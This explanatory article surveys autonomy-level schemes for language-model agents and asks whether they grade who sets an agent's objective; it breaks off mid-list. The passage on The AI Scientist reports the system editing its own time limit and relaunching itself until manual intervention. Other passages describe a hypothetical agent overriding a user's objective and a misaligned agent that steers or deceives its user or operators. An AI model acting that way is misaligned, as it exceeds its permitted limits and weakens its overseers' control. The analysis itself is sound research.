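# Autonomy levels for language-model agents and whether they score who chooses the objective

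## What an autonomy scale grades, and what choosing an objective means

A language-model agent is software that uses a language model, a program trained to produce text, to choose an action, then carries it out. It searches the web, runs code, sends an email or fills in a form, checks the result, and continues until it reaches an objective or gives up. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe the usual construction as a large general-purpose model with extra software for reasoning, memory and tool use.

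An autonomy level is a grade on an ordered scale of how far a language-model agent operates without human involvement or control. At the lowest level a person directs every action, and at the highest a person may watch or be absent altogether. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, regulators risk applying the same rules to an agent that runs a fixed workflow and to one that acts independently, which would burden the first needlessly or leave the second unchecked. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers proposed several schemes, which grade an agent by the role its user keeps (from operator to observer), by the AI's role or the human's share of the work, by the powers people give the agent, or by a profile that separates the complexity of its goals from its independence. The question for every scheme is whether the grade depends on who chooses the agent's objective or on who may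 change it.

Computer scientists were already divided on whose objective an agent pursues. Among the seven definitions of an agent that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect, Franklin and Graesser's, from 1997, describes a system acting "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Wooldridge's, from 1999, describes computer systems acting "in order to meet their design objectives". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, which they explain as working out and executing a sequence of actions towards specific goals without step-by-step guidance. This explanation concerns the steps, but "external direction" could also cover the goal, so the general definition doesn't settle whose objective an autonomous agent pursues.

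### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace graded autonomy back to a scale for underwater machinery. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Their ten levels circulate mostly through later restatements, such as those in Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). In substance they run as follows:

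1. The computer gives no help; the human makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers alternative actions.
3. The computer narrows the alternatives down.
4. The computer suggests one action.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to refuse, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and afterwards always informs the human.
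8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

Suppose a robot arm on the seabed has to take a nut off a bolt. At level 3, the computer displays a few possible grips and the operator picks one. At level 5, it proposes a grip and waits for approval. At level 7, it removes the nut and then tells the operator. In each case, the operator had already decided that the nut should come off.

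The scale divides one decision into parts (listing the options, choosing, approving, executing, reporting) and moves them from the human to the computer as the levels rise. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) likewise presents the levels as ways of dividing a decision-making process between the two. The scale doesn't specify which decision. It could be applied to the choice of objective, and the ten levels would then grade how that choice is divided, but nothing in the wording requires this. "Decides everything" at level 10 might be read to include what the arm is for, though none of the nine levels below leads up to that reading.

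Later revisions made the scale finer but still did not score who sets the objective. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split automation into four stages, none of which is setting the purpose: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. Shneiderman, who reports this refinement, objects instead to the scale's single dimension, which he calls "mind-limiting" because a designer can aim for high automation and high human control together. His objection is especially strong for objectives, because a person may keep full say over what a system is for while the computer does all the work. A single scale from human to computer will place that system near the top, as though the person had kept very little control.

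Engineers in this tradition probably saw no need to grade purposes, since they expected people to supply them. An account of supervisory control on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) website gives the human supervisor six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Planning is not quite the same as choosing an objective, but it comes first on the list and the human does it.

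### The driving levels and the choice of destination

The other, better-known scale that later authors borrow from is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, usually called J3016 after its document number. It defines six levels of driving automation. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued the document in 2014, and the current text dates from April 2021.

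The levels grade who performs what SAE International calls the dynamic driving task, meaning steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. At Level 0 the human driver does all of it. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the system performs the entire task under the conditions its maker designed it for, with a person ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person, because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself when something fails. A Level 5 system is not restricted to particular conditions and can drive on any road where a typically skilled human could.

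SAE International deliberately left choosing a destination out of that task. The document sorts the work of driving into three kinds. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. Tactical effort includes overtaking, changing lanes and picking a speed, and operational effort covers the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane. The graded task includes tactical and operational effort but excludes strategic functions such as "trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints". FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, presents the same exclusion as the current consensus.

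A driving automation level measures how much of the driving a system does once somebody has chosen the destination. Even a Level 5 car goes where its user sends it. In one of SAE International's own examples, an owner sends an empty Level 5 car to the airport to collect several family members and bring them home. The owner chooses the trip, although no human drives any part of it. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" partly for this reason. It points out that autonomy in law means self-government, and that even the most advanced driving systems "obey the commands of users".

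SAE International accepts that software may choose the timing, routes and even destinations of trips in a ride-hailing or delivery fleet, but adds that it does so "in accordance with purposes defined by the user", meaning whoever dispatches the fleet. Choosing destinations does not raise the car's level, because it is not part of the graded task, and the purpose behind the destinations still comes from the dispatcher.

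People who borrow J3016's numbering can easily miss two of its cautions. First, the levels name different divisions of labour, and SAE International denies that Level 4 is "better" than Level 3. Autonomy levels for agents, by contrast, are normally ranked from less autonomy to more. Second, the manufacturer assigns the level according to its design intent, because no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. A prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises from the driver's seat.

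### Objectives, subgoals and methods

The fleet example suggests that choosing a destination is not always the same as choosing an objective. A household example makes the terms easier to define.

A homeowner asks an agent to cut her electricity bill. The lower bill is the objective, the outcome the agent is working towards. The agent works out that it needs a year of meter readings and the end date of her current contract. Obtaining each of these is a subgoal, an intermediate outcome that the agent adopts because it serves an objective already fixed. The agent then downloads the readings from the supplier's website, compares tariffs in a spreadsheet and fills in the form to switch. Its method is the plan, tools and actions it uses to pursue the objective. The agent makes dozens of choices along the way, but the homeowner chose the objective.

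Suppose instead that she never mentioned electricity. The agent has standing access to her accounts, notices the bill, decides to cut it and starts work. This is objective selection by the agent, even if every later step is identical. Or suppose she did ask for a lower bill, but halfway through the agent decides that a cleaner supply is the better aim and signs her up for a more expensive tariff from a wind farm. This is objective revision, which means replacing or changing an objective after work on it has begun.

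A rough way to tell a subgoal from an objective is to imagine dropping it. An agent that collects meter readings to get a lower bill can skip them if a supplier offers a cheaper tariff without asking for them. If it dropped the aim of lowering the bill, it would have no reason to collect the readings.

The line between an objective and a subgoal depends on what somebody has already fixed. In the airport example, the airport is a destination, but it is also a step towards getting the family home. The sensible reference point is the outcome fixed by the agent's principal, the person, group or system on whose behalf it acts and who may direct it. Everything the agent chooses in order to reach that outcome is a subgoal, however large. This definition is harder to apply when the principal fixes a very broad outcome. If a company tells an agent to raise profits and the agent decides to launch a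 new product, it has formally chosen a subgoal, but most people watching would say it had chosen what to do with the company.

The boundary between subgoals and objectives is also unclear in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026). The paper separates the authority to carry out a task from the authority to break it into sub-tasks, to initiate new tasks without an external trigger, and to reorganise the collaboration itself. On its second-highest level, an AI may initiate sub-tasks within the work that others have assigned to it; on the highest, it may initiate new tasks. Starting a sub-task means choosing a subgoal, but starting a new task could mean either choosing a new objective or taking another step in a job that people handed over earlier.

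### Five decisions about an objective

"Who chose the objective?" sounds like a single question. In practice at least five decisions sit inside it, and different parties can hold them.

- Who proposes it? The homeowner may think of cutting the bill, or the agent may suggest it after reading a statement.
- Who settles what a loose request means? "Sort out the electricity" could mean a cheaper tariff, a greener one, or just getting the account into her name. This is an underspecified objective, and an agent that picks a meaning without asking has decided part of the objective itself.
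- Who approves it, so that work may start?
- Who may revise it once work has started?
- Who may end it, by calling the work off or by declaring it finished?

People most often confuse proposing an objective with approving it. Sheridan and Verplank's levels help separate the two if they are applied to the choice of objective. The agent could offer the homeowner several objectives (level 2), suggest one (level 4), start on it once she agrees (level 5), start unless she objects by tomorrow (level 6), or start and tell her later (level 7). Up to level 5 the agent only proposes, but from level 6 its choice can take effect without her agreement.

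Approval can also be so broad that it means little. If she once ticked a box marked "handle my household admin", people could reasonably disagree about whether she approved the attempt to cut the bill. They will then also disagree about how to score the agent under a scheme based only on whether a human approved the objective.

The homeowner may be able to stop an agent whose objective she never saw, so a stop button is not evidence of who chose the objective. Liu and colleagues, using an earlier checklist by Bommarito, count a defined objective and defined stopping conditions among six properties of an agentic system. An agent can have both properties whether the homeowner or the agent defined the objective and stopping conditions.

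### The paired-case test

The paired-case test compares the grades a scheme gives to two agents that differ only in who chose the objective. For example, suppose two agents cut the same electricity bill by the same steps, using the same model, tools and permissions under the same supervision. The homeowner gave one agent this objective, while the other chose it itself. Nobody has to build the agents, because the test only requires applying the scheme's criteria to each case.

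A scheme can fail to measure who chose the objective by giving both agents the same grade. It can also grade them differently for some other reason, which is harder to spot. For example, a scheme might count how often a person messages the agent. The agent that selected its own objective never needed the opening request, so it scores as more autonomous by one message. If the homeowner then sends that agent one message about something unrelated and the gap closes, the difference in grades came from the message count.

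Permissions cause a similar problem. An agent that finds its own work usually has wider access than one that waits for requests, so a scheme that grades access will separate the two even if it has no criterion about objectives. The two agents in the example therefore need the same access, even where that makes the example a little artificial.

Selection and revision need separate pairs of agents. In the selection pair, the agents differ at the start, as above. In the revision pair, the homeowner gives both agents the same objective, but at midday one must check with her before replacing the lower bill with a cleaner supply, while the other may make the change by itself. An agent can have either power without the other. A designer could let an agent pick its objective in the morning and then lock that objective for the day, or could build an agent that always starts from a human request but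 may depart from it freely. A scheme whose criteria cover only the opening request would give this second agent the same grade as one that starts from a human request and can never change its objective.

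## Levels defined by the user's role, from operator to observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role an agent's developer chooses to give its user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator makes most of the decisions and calls on the agent for help. An observer can read the agent's logs but can influence its work only by switching it off.

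### Autonomy, agency and capability

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers designed an agent to operate without user involvement, which can range from direct control to light supervision. They adapted this definition from robotics, where autonomy usually means the ability to run for a long time without a human operator. In their version the user may be another AI system, so a high level means little involvement by the user, whether human or AI. Because the definition depends on how the agent was designed, developers set its autonomy, regardless of how independently it could operate.

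They distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention for an action and carry it out. (They use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action, to avoid arguing over whether software can truly intend anything.) An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background of an application, doing large numbers of calculations without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy than the calculator agent.

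Feng and colleagues do not divide agency into levels, and in their examples it depends only on an agent's tools, even though their definition includes forming intentions. Forming an intention sounds a lot like adopting an aim, so under that definition the choice of objective would seem to count toward agency. They also mention that the reason for an action may come from an agent's own values as well as from what it observes.

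The paper also separates autonomy from capability, which is how well an agent performs, usually measured on benchmarks. A strong agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can have high autonomy if its task is simple and well defined.

This separation supports Feng and colleagues' main claim, that autonomy is a design decision. Developers can choose the level at which an agent runs without changing its capabilities or environment. SAE International has a similar rule for cars, in which the manufacturer's design intent determines the level of driving automation. Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies certify an agent's maximum level. They support their main claim with worked scenarios in which the same agent appears at all five levels. The scenarios are good evidence that developers can hold a capable agent back, but weaker evidence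 about the upper levels, because an agent that fails without help can't usefully run without a user. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy.

### One request at five levels

The agent in the scenarios uses a model comparable to the one behind OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which operates ordinary graphical interfaces. It can browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer that it shares with its user. The user asks it to help her understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same at every level. Feng and colleagues also name example systems for each level, based on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025.

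At Level 1 the user is the operator. She must manage the plan, and the agent may act only when she invokes it or approves its suggestion. The agent should also avoid choices that depend on her preferences, such as which data sources to trust. For example, she might decide to start with a web search, and the agent would suggest queries. While she reads, she can click for a summary, or highlight a concept and have the agent look for literature on it. When she later downloads datasets and opens a code editor, the agent offers to complete her code. Examples of Level 1 agents are Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas (a workspace for writing and coding with ChatGPT) and IdeaSynth (a tool for developing research ideas). Feng and colleagues think this level suits people who are learning a skill, and expert work in which a mistake would have serious consequences.

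At Level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and she edits it directly. She gives the agent the reports to read and summarise but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis for herself. The two then work in parallel. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells her, and she lets it skip the article. Both add their findings to a shared document, where she can change anything the agent has written. She can take over the agent's work at any point, for example if it starts looping on a search or inventing references. Developers must therefore provide a shared view of progress and a way for the user and agent to pass control to each other. Examples are OpenAI's Operator (a Level 2 agent despite its name), Cocoa, which lets a person and an agent plan and carry out work together, and Co-Gym, a framework for building and testing this kind of collaboration.

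At Level 3 the agent takes the initiative in planning, and the user becomes a consultant. For example, the agent proposes a broad literature review, closer reading of a few works, research questions drawn from that reading, and then data to help answer them. The user wants to review the research questions before any quantitative analysis, so she asks for a change and the agent removes the data step. As it works, it asks her which areas to explore further and checks its references with her. She can comment, pause the agent and have it redo a step, but she can't edit its work freely and may have no way to take over. This level requires an interface that draws out detailed feedback, beyond a simple yes or no. Examples include Gemini Deep Research, which compiles reports from web searches, and Replit Agent and GitHub Copilot Agent, which write software.

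At Level 4, the user is an approver. The agent also makes a plan, but shows it to her only so that she can see what it is doing. Before submitting the request, she can specify which actions need her permission, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent then finds sources, refines its research questions and picks datasets without her, returning when it needs a password or an access key for an analysis tool. Before compiling the final report, it asks her to confirm that a casual document with bullet points will do, and offers other formats if she refuses. A Level 3 agent might instead have asked her what she wanted from the report. A Level 4 agent must have a way to seek approval for consequential actions, with conditions that the user can customise. The examples are SWE-agent and Devin, which do software engineering, and Manus, a general assistant.

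At Level 5 the user is an observer. The agent drafts a plan and changes it as it finds new material. If something blocks it, it tries again or finds a way round. It writes its own research questions, revises them after more reading, downloads and analyses data, and writes a formal report with figures. The user can follow all this in the activity logs, but her only control is a required emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions where the material is so complex that user intervention would introduce errors, or where the agent runs in a closed environment and can't affect the outside world. Their two examples are Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which produces machine-learning papers.

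### Which choices move from user to agent

The scenarios contain several choices besides the plan, not all of which pass to the agent at the same level. The Level 1 scenario omits research questions and the form of the result, so its table entries for those two choices follow from the rule that an operator controls the whole workflow.

| Choice | Level 1: operator | Level 2: collaborator | Level 3: consultant | Level 4: approver | Level 5: observer |
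|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request | User | User | User | User | User |
| The plan | User | Agent drafts, user edits | Agent drafts and redrafts on request | Agent | Agent |
| Research questions | User | User | Agent, with user's review | Agent | Agent |
| Data to analyse | User | User | Agent, if user agrees to the step | Agent | Agent |
| Form of the result | User | User, with agent's help | User describes what she wants | Agent proposes, user confirms | Agent |

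Feng and colleagues deliberately keep the first row the same. They hold everything except autonomy constant, including the request, to show that autonomy can vary independently of capability and environment. This is a sensible way to make their point, but it can't show whether an agent that chose its own topic would score differently.

Most of the other rows concern method. Research questions are harder to classify because the user's request leaves the objective underspecified, in the sense defined earlier. Someone who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI could end up reading about wages, productivity, company profits or the price of electricity, and whoever writes the research questions largely decides which. At Level 2 the user makes that decision when she keeps the job of forming hypotheses, but by Level 4 the agent makes it without asking her.

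In this example, the scale therefore tracks who fills in a vague objective, but only because filling it in is part of the work, and higher levels give the agent more of the work. If the user had asked for one published unemployment figure, nobody would have needed research questions, and developers could still have built the agent at any of the five levels.

The levels also restrict the user's power to revise the objective, but indirectly, as one of many kinds of involvement that disappear at the higher levels. A Level 3 user gives what Feng and colleagues call higher-level directional guidance, so she could presumably steer the work towards a different question halfway through. At Level 5, a user who realises she asked for the wrong thing can only switch the agent off.

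The levels don't grade the agent's power to revise the user's request. A Level 5 agent makes "all decisions", which might include replacing the request, but the only changes in the scenario are to plans or approaches. Two observer-level agents would both meet the Level 5 criteria even if one had to stick to the original request and the other could abandon it.

In their open questions for Level 4, Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent, whose objective conflicts with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They ask how to detect and prevent this. Even with a hidden objective, the agent would stay at Level 4 as long as its user remained an approver.

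### The initial request

Feng and colleagues define a user as the human or AI system that makes an initial request for the agent's services, so the scale measures only what happens after a request.

The paper also distinguishes making a request from taking initiative. In its example, a person puts a medical question to a chatbot, which passes it to a specialised medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent replies with questions, it doesn't become the chatbot's user, because it is responding to the chatbot's request. Similarly, a Level 1 agent may proactively suggest ways to help and remains at Level 1 if it waits for approval. By the same reasoning, an agent that only suggested an objective and waited would not gain a level.

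Under this scheme, AI systems can be users, so an agent's objective may come from software. For example, a chatbot could choose a topic, hand it to a research agent and approve each consequential step. The research agent would be at Level 4 even if no person had chosen the topic or approved anything, because its level describes its relationship with its immediate user. To find out whether a human set the objective, a reader would have to trace the requests back to the first one.

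The request itself can't count as involvement, because then no agent that answers requests could be at Level 5, and the Level 5 agent in the running example starts from the same request as the others. The proposed method for checking an agent's level also starts from tasks that somebody else has chosen, since it measures how much help the agent needs on a benchmark.

An agent might notice a homeowner's electricity bill and decide to cut it without being asked. On a strict reading of "user", this agent has no user, so the scale can't assign it a level. A looser reading would treat the homeowner as the user because she installed the agent and gave it access to her accounts. Her role during the work would then determine the level, so the agent would get the same level as one she had asked to lower the bill.

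### How Voyager picks its tasks

The two observer-level examples seem to count against this interpretation, because both generate their own tasks. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write programs that control the player. Minecraft has no fixed storyline or final goal. Players gather materials, make tools from them, and use the better tools to reach rarer materials. Wang and colleagues therefore built a component, the automatic curriculum, to tell the agent what to try next.

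The curriculum is a prompt to GPT-4 that asks for one task at a time. It describes the player's situation, including possessions, equipment, nearby blocks and creatures, health and position, and lists the tasks completed and failed so far. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, adds background by posing questions about the game and answering them. Wang and colleagues introduce this information gradually. The earliest prompts contain only the basics, and later ones add details such as the time of day, which appears after 15 completed tasks. GPT-4 reasons about the player's progress and then names the next task, such as obtaining a wood log when the inventory is empty.

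Voyager also uses GPT-4 to write a program for the task. It runs the program in the game, then feeds any errors and the game's responses back to GPT-4 for another attempt. It uses GPT-4 a third time as a critic, to judge whether the player has succeeded. If so, Voyager stores the program in a library of skills for later use. After four failed rounds, it records the failure and goes back to the curriculum for a different task.

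The choice of tasks makes a large difference. When Wang and colleagues replaced Voyager's automatic curriculum with a random one, Voyager discovered 93% fewer items, because some tasks are too hard when attempted out of order. A hand-designed curriculum also did worse than the automatic one. It needed expert knowledge of the game and couldn't adapt to the player's current situation.

Yet people had decided a good deal before Voyager's first task. The prompt sets an "ultimate goal" of making as many different discoveries and completing as many different tasks as possible, and becoming the world's best Minecraft player. It prescribes short formats for tasks, such as mining a given number of blocks or killing a given number of creatures, and requires each task to be new and interesting but not too hard. The prompt also bars GPT-4 from proposing to build a shelter, even at night, because the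 player is supposed to keep exploring. GPT-4 must also avoid tasks that involve placing, building, planting or trading, because some of these tasks can only be verified by looking at the screen, and Voyager has no vision.

Under the earlier test for telling a subgoal from an objective, Voyager's tasks are subgoals. It can give up on smelting iron and still have a reason to look for sand, but without the aim of discovering diverse things, it would have no reason to do either. That aim is very broad, and somebody watching Voyager wander from a forest into a desert could fairly say that it was choosing what to do with its time. But Voyager can't propose building a house, which many human players would consider.

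### How The AI Scientist generates ideas

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) automates a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. Each run begins with a code template, a small working experiment that people have prepared. The system then proposes research ideas, edits the code to run experiments, writes a paper and submits it to an automated reviewer.

A language model reads an archive of earlier ideas and proposes a new one, with a description, an experiment plan, and scores for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It reviews and refines the proposal over several rounds, then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards ideas that are too close to existing work. One surviving idea concerned a denoising network, which produces simple two-dimensional shapes by removing noise from random points. The system proposed splitting the network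 into two branches, one for overall structure and one for local detail, and scored the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 each for feasibility and novelty.

Lu and colleagues describe the system as "free to explore any possible research direction" once it has a template, but in the experiments they chose three areas for it: diffusion models (the area of the denoising idea), small language models, and grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has learned its training data. They supplied the datasets, and the system couldn't download more complex ones. They also gave it one or two simple example ideas, such as changing the learning rate, and had it generate about 50 more.

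The diffusion run with Claude Sonnet 3.5, the strongest of the four models tested, produced 51 ideas. The model judged 49 of them novel, and 38 became completed papers. The ideas were often very similar across runs and even across models, which suggests that the choice was less open than it appears from these counts.

The design allows automated reviews of finished papers to influence later ideas, so that the system builds on its own discoveries. To save time, however, Lu and colleagues generated the ideas without waiting for the reviews. Once the system starts work on an idea, it can use the results of one experiment to plan the next, up to five times, but this changes only how it pursues the idea it has already adopted.

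Some runs escaped the limits people had set. When experiments took too long, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until someone had to intervene manually. Neither episode involved a new research objective. If the manual intervention amounted to stopping the run, it also broadly fits Level 5, because an observer can still shut the system off.

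*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a later version that gives the system more freedom. In its template-free mode, the model starts from a more general prompt and can propose any novel ideas it likes, in the style of an exciting grant proposal. The system also writes its first experimental code from scratch. The prompt still gives it the role of an AI researcher, so the field stays fixed. An instruction about refining ideas limits how far it may depart from its first proposal: "Stick to the spirit of the original idea unless there are glaring issues."

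### Why both systems are at Level 5

Feng and colleagues list Voyager and The AI Scientist at Level 5 without discussing how either chooses its tasks. At this level, the agent plans and executes everything, and the user can only monitor it through logs or switch it off. Both systems fit these criteria because nobody takes part while they run.

The Voyager experiments come close to a direct comparison between tasks chosen by the agent and tasks chosen by people. In the exploration runs, Voyager's curriculum chose the tasks, although people had written the broad goal behind them. Wang and colleagues also cleared Voyager's inventory, put it in a new world and told it to make a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. GPT-4 broke each of these four tasks into subgoals, and Voyager succeeded in all three attempts at each. Nobody helped in either setting, so Voyager is at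 Level 5 whether its curriculum or a person chooses the task.

Wang and colleagues had people help Voyager build structures. A person could replace the critic and comment on what the structure looked like, or replace the curriculum and break the project into steps. Either arrangement would move Voyager below Level 5 because a person now contributes during the work, but only a person who replaces the curriculum picks the next task.

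The two versions of The AI Scientist support the same conclusion. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* describes the template-free version's research cycle as "more autonomous". On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the version with templates is already at the highest level, so greater freedom to choose a topic can't raise the level. This comparison isolates the choice of objective less well than Voyager's does, because the template-free version also writes code that people used to supply.

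Both examples generate their own tasks, probably because an agent that runs for hours without a user needs some way to decide what to do next. A curriculum or an archive of ideas provides one. High autonomy doesn't require an agent to set its own aims, though someone who learned the scale from these examples could easily conclude that Level 5 agents do. The calculator agent that Feng and colleagues use to explain high autonomy runs unsupervised in the background and only does the sums it is given.

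## Levels defined by the AI's role or the human's share of the work

Feng and colleagues name their levels after what the user does, while an older scale from Google DeepMind names them after what the AI does. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues presented that scale in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They mainly wanted to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They added levels of autonomy because they think a system's risks depend on how people use it as well as on what it can do.

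### From tool to agent

The autonomy levels refer to a set of capability grades. An Emerging system performs as well as an unskilled human or somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an Expert system the 90th and an Exceptional system the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms all humans. A narrow system must reach its grade on a clearly defined set of tasks, and a general system must reach it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues graded the ChatGPT of September 2023 as general but only Emerging.

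The table gives their description of each autonomy level and the capability at which they think people are likely to deploy and adopt that level successfully.

| Autonomy level | Description | Examples | Likely with | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | "human does everything" | Sketching on paper, typing in a text editor | No AI | Those that already exist |
| 1: AI as a tool | The human has full control of the task and hands routine parts of it to the AI | Search engines, grammar checkers, an app that translates a sign | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
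| 2: AI as a consultant | The AI does a substantial part of the work, but "only when invoked by a human" | Summarising documents, generating code, recommending most of a person's entertainment | Expert narrow or Emerging general AI | Too much trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: AI as a collaborator | The human and the AI work together as equals and coordinate "goals & tasks" as they go | Training with a chess program, socialising with AI personalities | Expert narrow or Competent general AI | Treating the AI as a person, rapid social change |
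| 4: AI as an expert | "AI drives interaction; human provides guidance & feedback or performs sub-tasks" | Advancing scientific discovery, as in protein folding | Expert general AI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, declining belief that humans are exceptional |
| 5: AI as an agent | "fully autonomous AI" | Autonomous personal assistants ("not yet unlocked") | Exceptional or Superhuman general AI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

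"Consultant" means nearly opposite things on the two scales. Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that waits until a human calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for a user who gives feedback while the agent takes the lead. Feng and colleagues' Level 3 is therefore closest to Morris and colleagues' Level 4, where the human offers guidance to an AI that drives the interaction. A product description that only mentions "consultant-level autonomy" could mean either. "Agent" is also ambiguous, because Morris and colleagues reserve the word for their top level, while Feng and colleagues use it for systems at all five of theirs.

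### How capability unlocks a level

Morris and colleagues describe higher autonomy levels as "unlocked" by capability. For most levels they give two capability thresholds, one at which successful use becomes possible and another at which it becomes likely. An AI consultant, for example, is possible with Competent narrow AI but likely only with Expert narrow or Emerging general AI. The rating required of a general system is lower because its abilities are uneven. It may be Emerging overall but Competent or even Expert at a few tasks, and people can rely on it for those.

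Morris and colleagues think Levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the AI is good at the task and also knows when to ask a human for help, can model what people are thinking, and has some social and emotional skill.

People don't have to use the highest level of autonomy available. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people will still need to drive manually during lessons, driving tests, and extreme weather that defeats the sensors, and some will drive for pleasure. Similarly, Morris and colleagues expect that developers might build AGI but decide not to deploy it autonomously, or might choose different levels of autonomy for different settings.

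This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' view that developers choose an agent's autonomy while its capabilities stay fixed. Morris and colleagues add a rough upper limit to that choice. But the two groups disagree about which systems have reached the top level. Feng and colleagues put Voyager and The AI Scientist at Level 5, while the September 2025 revision of Morris and colleagues' DeepMind paper still describes Level 5 assistants as not yet unlocked.

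The likely reason is an extra condition that Morris and colleagues call implicit in their definition. A Level 5 AI must be able to act in an aligned way without continuous human oversight and consult humans when appropriate. An agent qualifies for the observer level if it runs without its user's involvement, even if it performs badly.

### Goals at the collaborator level

The word "goals" appears in only one of the six descriptions, at Level 3, where the human and the AI coordinate goals as well as tasks. The examples don't settle whether this means they choose the objective together. Suppose a chess student wants to stop losing endgames, and the program, after analysing her games, suggests that she work on her openings. If they agree on openings, they have coordinated a goal, but it is only a subgoal if her objective all along was to become a better player. The other example, socialising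 with an AI personality for entertainment, has hardly any objective to coordinate.

It's also unclear whether an arrangement without shared goals would qualify as Level 3. The student might insist on studying endgames and then work through positions with the program as an equal. Strictly, that meets only half of the Level 3 description. But it doesn't fit Level 2, because the program does more than wait for her to invoke it, or Level 4, because the program isn't in charge. A grader would probably leave it at Level 3 because of the equal partnership, even though the student alone chose the goal.

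The descriptions of Levels 4 and 5 don't mention goals. The human controls the task at Level 1 and shares its goals with the AI at Level 3, so one could read the AI as leading on goals at Level 4 and setting them alone at Level 5. "Fully autonomous" is broad enough to allow this reading.

The other reading, which fits the rest of the paper better, is that people still supply the goals and the AI takes over the work. The paper's example of a personal assistant fits this reading, since an assistant works for somebody. Morris and colleagues also imagine a very capable AI deceiving its operators while pursuing a "mis-specified goal", which suggests that somebody tried to specify one. They call for interfaces that help people specify tasks more clearly, which would matter less if the AI chose its own. But they never state that a Level 5 AI takes its objective from a person, so a reader could reasonably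 prefer the first reading.

Other work addresses the choice of objective more explicitly. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) defines three levels of AGI, drawing on Morris and colleagues. At the highest level, a system evolves with no human intervention "given a certain goal, possibly vague and high-level". In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) treat autonomy as a separate dimension from goal-directed behaviour, which includes forming objectives.

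If people do supply the goals at Level 5, then the AI, oddly, has more say over goals as a collaborator than it does when fully autonomous. If they don't, the level descriptions don't mention the most consequential change on the scale.

On either reading, the wording fits both agents in a paired-case test. Morris and colleagues discuss a test, proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI is given $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1,000,000. An AI that did this unaided would fit the description "fully autonomous AI", even though a person chose the objective. An AI that had the same money and decided for itself to multiply it would also fit.

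The condition about consulting humans looks more useful for objective revision. An assistant that replaces a homeowner's cheap tariff with a wind farm's expensive one without asking her has arguably failed to consult her when it should have. But Morris and colleagues don't list the decisions that call for consultation. An assistant that failed the condition also wouldn't drop to Level 4, because the homeowner still isn't guiding it. It would remain autonomous, though nobody should have deployed it.

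Morris and colleagues associate Level 5 with two risks, concentration of power and misalignment. Concentration of power is a serious worry when an AI faithfully pursues whatever its owner wants, while replacing the owner's objective with another is one form of misalignment. Someone who knows only that a system is at Level 5 can't tell which risk to worry about more.

### The Human Agency Scale

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, approach the division of labour from the human's side. Their Human Agency Scale grades a task by how much human involvement it needs:

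- H1: the AI agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
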